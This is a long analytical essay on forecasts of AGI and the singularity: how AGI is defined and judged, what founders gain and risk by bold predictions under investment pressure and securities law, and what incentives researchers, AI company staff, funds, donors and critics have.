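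Riemer and Peter also argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a person, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that today's AI does not exceed human intelligence, which relies on the same comparison. Several people have tried the better approach of replacing the single comparison with a list of tasks.

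### Definitions that someone can judge

The Forecasting Research Institute had to define AGI before it could ask its expert panel, LEAP, when to expect it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that can outdo a professional who is better than 90 per cent of her colleagues in 2025. It must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at managing a hotel would not qualify. In each job, it must outdo the professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as she does.

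The institute asked panellists when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, so a vote among experts would settle the question. They might misjudge a close case, but they could hardly miss a clear one. Even careful people find it difficult to be precise, though, and a footnote in the same report sets a considerably higher bar by describing AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks.

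Marcus agreed to a different test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level of skill | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; answer searching questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; pick up almost any new video game within hours |
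| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The two men limited how much help the AI can have. Each task should need no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and using a separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count. They later made the mathematical task more exact by requiring AI to convert the proofs in all twenty of twenty papers. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome.

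If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even, so the bet commits him to much more than general optimism. In an early estimate on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance.

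The bet still has about thirteen months to run. In his reply to Altman, Marcus, who is a party to the bet, counted no more than two of the ten tasks as done, but that was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The judges could well be more generous, for instance about the mathematics. But even an AI that managed all six tasks in the first two groups would also have to manage two of the four hardest, so Brundage could lose even if AI matched most professionals at their own work. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AGI in the ordinary sense had not arrived.

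Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because money depended on it. Their partnership once included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through each version. In 2019, OpenAI chose Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's 2018 charter had described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two companies could argue for years about whether a system met that description, since nobody keeps a list of all economically valuable work.

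A 2023 agreement, which the press reported the following year, replaced that test with the profit figure of about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but neither implies the other. A company could earn that much from advertising with a mediocre chatbot, or build a brilliant machine and give it away. The new test also depended on whether OpenAI's systems were *able* to generate the profit, which someone would still have had to judge.

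In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced terms with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria. In February 2026, the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

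So by September, when Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether he was right.

### Who moves the standard?

Defenders of singularity forecasts often reply that sceptics change their standards too, saying that a test of intelligence never mattered once a machine has passed it. This reply has some merit. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine might count as thinking if it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and researchers have reported for years that AI can do so. In the summer of 2026 Seth told Live Science that Turing's test was "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He acknowledged that the benchmark had moved because "what it takes to convince us changes", and he set a new standard for the singularity, which "has got to be good at everything and change everything".

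Seth's reason is good, since typed text shows only a little of what people mean by intelligence, but it would have been just as good in 1950. Anyone who accepted Turing's test while machines were failing it ought to admit that machines have now passed, even if they now think it was a poor test. There is no sign, though, that Seth ever promised to accept its result.

Musk, by contrast, lowered his standard. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* records that in 2024 Musk guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In July 2026, half a year after the deadline, Musk wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Events could have contradicted his 2024 forecast, but the 2026 claim was already true when he made it, since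 even a pocket calculator is superhuman at some things.

People can reasonably change a standard after learning that it was a bad one, provided they say so and accept the result under the old one. Marcus has made it hard for himself to do otherwise, because he agreed to his ten tasks three years before the deadline and let other people judge them. Neither side's habit of moving the standard excuses the other's. When critics change their standards, that doesn't make a forecast with no standard any easier to check.

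Companies can also replace the whole target. On the day in September 2026 when OpenAI published its research figures and Pachocki's essay, Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was the company's "new AGI". The new term may be an improvement. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal included an event and a date but no probability, and OpenAI says it met the goal by its own measurements. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders could check that forecast much more easily if OpenAI says beforehand what the system must do and lets someone else test it.

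## What founders gain and lose by bold predictions

A founder who names a date can be proved wrong. Musk has already missed at least one such date for AI, yet he and the other company leaders keep offering new ones. The usual explanation is that a bold forecast attracts investors, staff, customers and friendly politicians long before anyone can check it. Whether founders benefit overall depends on how much extra support the boldness attracts and how much a missed date hurts them.

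### Investment

The sums at stake are very large. In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO. Musk's rocket company SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its IPO that June.

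It is hard to tell how much of this money Amodei's forecasts brought in. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion the following May. Well before December, Amodei was already predicting AI that would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, so the forecast alone can't explain the fivefold rise that followed. Sales explain more of it, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May. But $965 billion is about twenty times that, and investors who pay so much expect sales to keep growing fast. A forecast that AI will soon do much of the world's work gives them a reason to expect that growth.

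OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 suggests that a grand claim isn't enough by itself to sell shares. In September, the month in which Brockman said he believed the company had reached AGI, investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by December the company had cut the plan to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it expected, and had moved its IPO to 2027. The deal described in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) was still priced nearly 50% above the company's previous valuation of $852 billion.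 But Garfinkle had mentioned reports in June that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's. Investors heard grand forecasts from both companies and seem to have considered their finances too.

A bold promise matters most when a company has no financial results to show. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Cooley. The April 2026 fundraising valued the company at $5.1 billion, although it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, as The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* pointed out. Silver's record is an obvious alternative explanation for the investment, since an unknown founder with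 the same mission statement would probably have raised nothing.

One investor who disliked Silver's pitch described it for a Forbes report, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026). Silver talked for half an hour without slides or a memo, and said that even toasters could have AI. The investor found this absurd, and the firm remained unconvinced. But a forecast that puts off most investors can still help a founder raise money, because sceptics stay away and the few believers set the price.

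Some of Ineffable's investors also paid far less for their shares than the headline valuation suggests. The company sold shares in two batches. In the first, the venture capital firm Sequoia and others invested $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before the new money. About a month later, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, more than seventy times as high. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, calls the practice a scam and says founders use the inflated figure to impress employees and later investors. Sequoia's Shaun Maguire calls that criticism unfair because the later investors chose to offer the higher price.

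### Staff and customers

A high valuation and a grand mission should both help a company to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September 2026 Silver had recruited six people with the title of "cofounder", four of them from Google DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, so they may have joined because of him rather than the mission. They also left a company that had already made human-level AI its main goal. Kahn lists several other young companies with the same ambition, including Safe Superintelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. So many employers promise superintelligence that a founder gains little by making the same promise, though she might lose good candidates by promising less.

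An inflated valuation can hurt the employees it attracts. Start-ups often pay staff partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Huxiu reports that for people who join after a deal like Ineffable's, that price is close to the headline valuation. They gain only if the company becomes worth more than that, whereas the first investors gain even if the company loses most of its value.

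Customers are harder to win with a forecast because they can try the product. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in 2025 as being like a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence", and anyone who doubted the claim could quickly test it. A forecast matters more when customers pay now for something they will get later. From 2016, Tesla sold an option called "Full Self-Driving", for as much as $15,000 by 2022, on the promise that software updates would eventually let the car drive itself. In August 2025, a federal judge in California let customers who said Tesla had misled them sue as a group.

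### Influence over regulation

Forecasts may also shape what politicians think they can do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed fifteen hours of testimony from six US Senate subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024. It grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses pressed and senators repeated: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that the American approach of light regulation served the nation's interests and values.

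Her best evidence is that a caveat of Altman's was dropped between two hearings. At the first, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

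Leach has less evidence that the senators got these ideas from the industry. She quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the genie had left its bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The highest estimate of AGI's value, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call for a pause. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but by her own list, eight of the 21 were wholly in that industry and three partly in it. Senators who repeat a founder's phrases may also still vote against what the founder wants.

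The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because if AGI will solve every hard problem, building it comes before any other remedy. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the world should build more data centres. The institute adds that a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to leave today's AI alone, since if one company doesn't build AGI, another will.

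O'Sullivan says timing helps too, and he agrees with Belsunces Gonçalves that a distant date delays accountability. His window of five to twenty years fits Hassabis's 2025 forecast much better than Musk's and Amodei's forecasts of one or two years.

### A worked example

To weigh the gains of a bold prediction against the cost of being wrong, suppose a founder wants to raise $10 billion. She has a 30 per cent chance of getting the money if she announces that AGI will arrive within two years, and a 15 per cent chance if she gives a sober estimate. The bold date has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and a miss will cost her $0.5 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. For simplicity, assume that her gain is the money she raises and that the sober estimate carries no such cost.

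| Claim | Expected money raised | Expected cost of a miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 30% of $10 billion = $3 billion | 90% of $0.5 billion = $0.45 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Sober | 15% of $10 billion = $1.5 billion | None | $1.5 billion |

The bold claim is worth $1.05 billion more to the founder than the cautious one, even though she expects to be wrong. It brings in an extra $1.5 billion on average before counting the cost of a miss. With a 90% chance of missing, the cautious claim is better only if a miss would cost her more than about $1.67 billion.

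Whether the founder gains from a bold prediction depends just as much on how far it sways investors. If a missed prediction costs $0.5 billion, she gains only if making it raises her chance of funding from 15 per cent to more than 19.5 per cent. It might not raise her chance that much with investors who look mainly at the accounts.

A founder's later fundraising plans also matter. Suppose she will need another $50 billion in a few years, and missing her predicted date lowers her chance of getting it by four percentage points. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is enough by itself to make the sober estimate the better choice. A founder who never expects to raise money again can ignore this loss.

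Finally, the founder may not bear the whole cost of a missed prediction. O'Sullivan calls the AI boom "a heads-we-win, tails-you-lose arrangement", in which companies and their investors keep the profits if the promises come true and the public pays for stranded data centres if they don't. Suppose a miss does $2 billion of damage. If all of it falls on the founder, the bold claim is worth only $1.2 billion, and she should make a sober one instead. If three quarters of it falls on other people, her own cost is back to $0.5 billion, and the bold claim is the better choice for her.

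### What a missed date has cost

Musk has a long public record of missed dates, for cars as well as for AI.

| When he said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| April 2019 | Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a driver, in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
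| 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | The date passed without such a system |
| July 2025 | Tesla's driverless rides will probably reach half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served only a few areas |

Marcus notes that Musk was talking about the singularity as early as 2017, and jokes that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job.

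Musk's missed deadlines have not kept investors away. Tesla was worth about $45 billion in April 2019 and more than $1 trillion at the end of 2025. SpaceX raised its $75 billion about six months after Musk's deadline for AI had passed. But Tesla also sold about five times as many cars in 2023 as in 2019, and SpaceX builds rockets that work. Nobody can observe what either company would be worth if Musk had met his deadlines or never set any. Many other founders who promised too much went bankrupt, so anyone who studies only survivors like Musk will underestimate the risk.

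During the dot-com boom, investors rewarded companies for adopting a fashionable label. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 per cent more than the market's movements would predict. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot, and the gains did not fade soon afterwards. In a 2005 follow-up study, Cooper, Rau and three colleagues found that companies that dropped their dot-com names after the market crashed gained about 64 per cent over sixty days.

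A new name is a much smaller matter than a false statement, which can cost a firm far more. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 firms that US regulators pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm. Damage to the firms' reputations, which reduced sales and made borrowing more expensive, cost them more than seven times as much as all the penalties combined. Musk's career suggests that investors forgive missed robotaxi deadlines much more readily than false accounts.

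### What the law punishes

American law makes a similar distinction between vague praise and claims that people can check. To prove securities fraud, investors or regulators generally have to show that someone knowingly or recklessly misled investors about a fact that mattered to them. Courts excuse "puffery", which is praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on, such as a founder's claim that her company will change the world. But if she says her software completes nine out of ten purchases without human help, someone can check that claim against the records.

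Regulators have used this rule against "AI washing", the practice of claiming to use AI that a company doesn't have or barely uses. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. These cases concerned what the products could do at the time, not when AGI would arrive.

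Musk's legal disputes show the same distinction between claims about the present and predictions. In August 2018 he wrote that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's public shareholders. The SEC accused him of fraud because he had said the funding was already in place when it was not. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and he stepped down as chairman. In 2024, by contrast, a federal judge dismissed a suit by shareholders who said he had exaggerated Tesla's progress on self-driving.

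A 1995 law gives public companies' forecasts extra protection through a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. The statement must concern the future, come from an eligible speaker and fall outside the law's exceptions, as FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* explains. If the company labels the statement as a forecast and warns of the specific things that could go wrong, investors usually can't win damages when those things happen. Even without a warning, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the protection covers speech as well as writing. The protection can also spare a company the expensive search through internal documents that pushes many defendants to settle.

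The safe harbour does not cover private companies, and the U.S. Code also excludes forecasts made "in connection with an initial public offering". A company going public can still make forecasts, but it has to defend them under the ordinary rules. Such companies generally don't share projections with the public, according to the law professor Amanda Rose in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. So a founder faces the greatest legal risk when she most wants investors to listen. Separate "gun-jumping" rules restrict what a company may say while it prepares to go public. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome changes to these rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

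These limits apply much more to founders' claims about their companies than to their claims about the world. Amodei published his essay on recursive self-improvement in September 2026, between Anthropic's confidential filing in June and its IPO in November. Musk has forecast that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humanity in about five years, but he didn't mention any company's sales or profits in that forecast, so an investor who lost money would struggle to base a lawsuit on it.

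### The cost of being believed

A founder can also suffer because people take her forecast seriously. If AI is about to cause mass unemployment, voters have good reason to want it stopped. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he cited the industry's own predictions about jobs. Two months earlier, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would favour it. Anthropic still held the largest IPO in history a year later, but such an attack might have done more harm to a less popular company.

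Bold predictions about AI can also cost other companies money. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of all-powerful AI has fed the idea of an arms race with China and led to increasingly aggressive export controls. In April 2025 Nvidia said that new limits on its sales to China would cost it up to $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, therefore has a commercial reason to play down such talk, and that June he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

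Other executives gain when people expect AGI later. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent", a standard AI was nowhere near meeting. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI still contained the AGI clause, so Microsoft stood to benefit from a demanding standard. Nadella may well have believed what he said, as Altman may believe his own forecasts.

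Silver benefits from being both sceptical about his rivals and bold about his own company. He tells investors that the industry's current way of training AI has no long-term future, and that his company can reach superintelligence another way.

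## What researchers, forecasters and critics gain

Like the founders of AI companies, many other people who comment on singularity forecasts gain if the public believes one answer rather than another. University researchers compete for grants, company staff own shares, some forecasters run investment funds or live on donations, and some critics have books to sell. A reader who doubts Altman or Musk because of what they stand to gain has reason to consider what these people stand to gain too.

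### Grants, papers and press releases

Scientists compete for funding, for publication in journals and at conferences, and for the newspaper coverage their universities want. Their competitors' work may be just as good, so they have a reason to make their own sound better. Funders can add to the pressure. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, tells applicants that reviewers will score a project's "significance" and "innovation", so few applicants will describe their project as a small improvement on the last one.

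Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives that a writer could delete, or replace with a more neutral word, without changing the information in the sentence. They found 139 such adjectives whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020, of which 130 became more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one such adjective rose from 72 per cent to 97 per cent. "Novel" increased the most, while "groundbreaking", "incredible" and "stellar" did not appear at all in 1985. Adjectives as a whole were about as common in 2020 as in 1985, so applicants were not simply using more of them.

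The study measures salesmanship better than it measures hype, because some of the methods described as "novel" were new. It also can't show that salesmanship helps win grants, because Millar and colleagues had no access to rejected applications, which may have used the same words just as often. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), the same three researchers found that 133 of the 139 adjectives had also become more common in papers reporting NIH-funded research. The NIH's staff seem to use more of this language too. According to *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, 138 of the 139 adjectives had become more common in the agency's announcements of new funding. Applicants who promise a "transformative" project may therefore only be repeating what the agency asked for.

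Exaggeration in press releases is easier to measure, because a reader can compare each release with the paper it describes. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, which 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories with the original papers. They looked for three ways a release could go further than the paper.

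| Kind of exaggeration | Share of relevant releases with it | Releases with it that made the news | Releases without it that made the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 59% | 52% |
| A stronger claim of cause and effect, based on a correlation | 33% | 57% | 50% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 50% | 43% |

Journalists covered the exaggerated releases slightly more often in all three groups, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The samples were too small to rule out a real advantage of 20 percentage points. So exaggerating may not get a university extra coverage, but it probably does affect what newspapers print. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81 per cent of the resulting stories did so too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Universities may have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements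 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found this fault in 28 per cent of releases in 2014 and 13 per cent in 2015, after Sumner's study had drawn wide attention, though the fall may have had other causes.

### Overclaiming in AI papers

AI researchers often exaggerate by claiming that a new method beats all earlier ones. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) checked 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference, more than 80 per cent of which made such a claim. In papers on classifying images, the typical improvement was one percentage point of accuracy and the typical test used 500 images, so the new method got about five more images right than its closest rival, which can easily happen by luck. The researchers estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of these papers,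 and above 30 per cent in 58 per cent of them. Papers on outlining organs or tumours did better, but just over half were still above 5 per cent. The researchers had to assume how often two methods succeed on the same images, because papers rarely report this, but other plausible values gave similar results.

Bigger tests of general-purpose models have a related weakness. If model A beats model B by ten points on one task but loses by one point on each of four others, A ranks higher because its average is 1.2 points higher, even though B is better at four of the five tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked for this kind of fragility among the leading models on ten public rankings, testing whether the winner's lead was more than negligible, whether it won on more than 60 per cent of tasks, and whether it would stay ahead if up to a fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the comparisons,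 the winner failed at least one test. It still had the best average, but "state of the art", a phrase that often appears in over 30 per cent of abstracts at major AI conferences, suggests more than the best average.

The language of AI papers has also become more sensational. Rangarajan and Krishnan found in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per hundred words between 2015 and 2024. The rise was slower outside machine learning. Ambition may not explain all of it, because the gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, when researchers could use chatbots to help them write.

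Academics can also make AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical work such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart. It was only a third as large in papers that stated when the tests took place, so its exact size is uncertain. Yet just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap, outdated model.

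Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that sceptics choose weak models on purpose. Papers with negative conclusions used models no further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. Slow publication and the price of the best models are more likely explanations for the lag.

These habits give researchers little reason to predict the singularity. A researcher can get a paper accepted by overstating how much her method improves on others, but referees would be unlikely to reward her for adding that superintelligence will arrive in 2029, and for most of the field's history they would probably have held it against her.

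### Why academics avoided superintelligence

An academic's career depends on the opinion of other academics, who referee her papers, judge her grant applications and decide whether to hire her. If most of them regard superintelligence as science fiction, she can protect her reputation by not writing about it. AI researchers were also cautious because they remembered that governments had cut their funding after earlier promises failed, and one colleague's wild prediction might lead to more cuts for everyone. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

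This suspicion was reasonable given the field's record, but it makes the academic silence hard to interpret. Suppose a third of AI researchers in 2010 privately thought that superintelligence was likely within their lifetimes. If nearly all of them kept quiet to protect their careers, the journals would have looked much the same as if nobody had believed it. So the lack of academic papers on the subject was weak evidence that experts had considered the idea and rejected it, and no evidence that they secretly agreed with it.

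The stigma of discussing superintelligence has weakened since company leaders began to talk about it in public. A professor who discusses it now may be invited to advise a government or testify before the US Senate, as Stuart Russell did. Some of her colleagues will still think less of her, and a professor who calls the idea a fairy tale, as Newport does, may win respect from others. Academics can now gain from either position, so their opinions are no longer obviously braver or more disinterested than anyone else's.

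### People who work at AI companies

Staff at AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models and failed experiments. But they usually can't publish this evidence, so listeners have to take their conclusions on trust and have reason to be cautious.

Money is one reason forecasts of a singularity are often treated as hype. Before Anthropic's IPO, Fore (2026) reported that it would bring employees unprecedented wealth, and that the company's leaders worried about people who cared more about money than about the mission. Much of that wealth depends on what investors expect AI to do. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. An employee with $5 million of shares at the end of the first day would have about $2.8 million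 at a valuation of $1 trillion. This can affect her judgement even if she is honest, because it is more pleasant to believe a forecast that makes her rich.

The other reason is that her colleagues tend to agree with her. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. Nolan reports that most early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Before they joined, these people already believed that AI would become extremely powerful, so their agreement afterwards adds little evidence. Amodei also works hard to maintain a common outlook. He said in February 2026 that he spent at least a third of his time on the company's culture, Fortune reported.

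To take an extreme case, suppose a hundred researchers have the same evidence and thirty of them think AGI is near. If those thirty join AI companies and the other seventy stay at universities, each group will be unanimous, even though neither knows anything the other doesn't. A gap between industry and academic forecasts, such as the LEAP panel can measure, may therefore reflect who chose which job as well as who knows more. It would be more informative to ask company employees whether they have changed their minds since they joined, and what they saw that changed them.

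Anthropic's staff are also less uniform than they were. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and five people, three of them former employees, told Nolan it had at times struggled to keep its safety-minded culture. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined more than a hundred people outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Neither side in this quarrel says AI will stay weak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler has an interest too, since he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and its services matter more if people distrust the companies' own safety work.

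### A fund and a foundation

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay that predicted rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that basis. OpenAI fired him that April over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion (Goldman, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, 2025). At its peak in 2026 it had $45 billion and eight employees, according to The Decoder.

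In July 2026 Aschenbrenner told investors that his fund had returned 439 per cent in the first half of the year, and invited them to invest more. Within days AI shares had fallen sharply, the fund's lenders wanted their money back, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reported a July loss of about 67 per cent. At those rates, $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $178 by the end of July, still a gain of nearly 80 per cent in seven months.

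The fund has since begun to recover. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported on 19 November 2026 that the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and might raise more money in 2027. By the end of September the fund had also bought a stake worth more than $440 million in SharonAI, which rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October, though Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the fund may have sold its stake by then.

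Aschenbrenner therefore gains if other people come to share his view, because they may invest in his fund or push up the price of what it owns. Unlike most commentators, he also loses a lot of money if he is wrong. But his results so far are weak evidence about superintelligence. A fund that borrows a dollar for every dollar of its own loses 80 per cent of its own money when the shares it holds fall by 40 per cent, even if they recover a year later. The 439 per cent gain was no better evidence, because AI shares can soar when companies buy a lot of chips, whether or not those chips ever run a superintelligence.

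Other forecasters depend on donors. MIRI, the institute that warns of human extinction, is a charity. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended granting it about $7.7 million over two years. If MIRI announced that superintelligence was a century away, many of its donors would have less reason to give. Donors presumably chose MIRI because they already agreed with it, so their money may not have changed anyone's opinion, but it does affect which opinions have full-time advocates.

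MIRI wants to stop the AI companies from building superintelligence, but both sides gain financially when people think it is near, because investors then put more money into the companies and worried donors give more to MIRI. Their agreement that it could come soon is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

### What critics sell

Critics of AI hype also have an audience to keep. Marcus writes a newsletter with paid subscriptions, and he attacked the AI industry in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. He has also argued for decades that neural networks alone will not produce general intelligence, so his standing as a scientist depends partly on being right about this. If he loses his bet with Brundage, the harm to his reputation will be greater than the $2,000 he will owe to charity.

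Academic critics can gain a field of research. Belsunces Gonçalves presents his paper on deep hype as a contribution to the new field of "hype studies", which held its first conference in September 2025 at his own university in Barcelona. Scholars who study hype need examples of it, and a bigger example makes a paper more important. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "the largest contemporary sociotechnical fiction", meaning an imagined technology that people treat as real enough to fund and plan for. Such a claim could also help in a grant application. He may still be right about AGI, since researchers in every field need something to study.

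These rewards are tiny compared with a $5 billion stake in Anthropic, and larger rewards are usually more tempting. But a writer with a few thousand subscribers who pay to read that AI is overrated may find it as hard to change her mind as a fund manager does, and she would have to do it in front of her subscribers.

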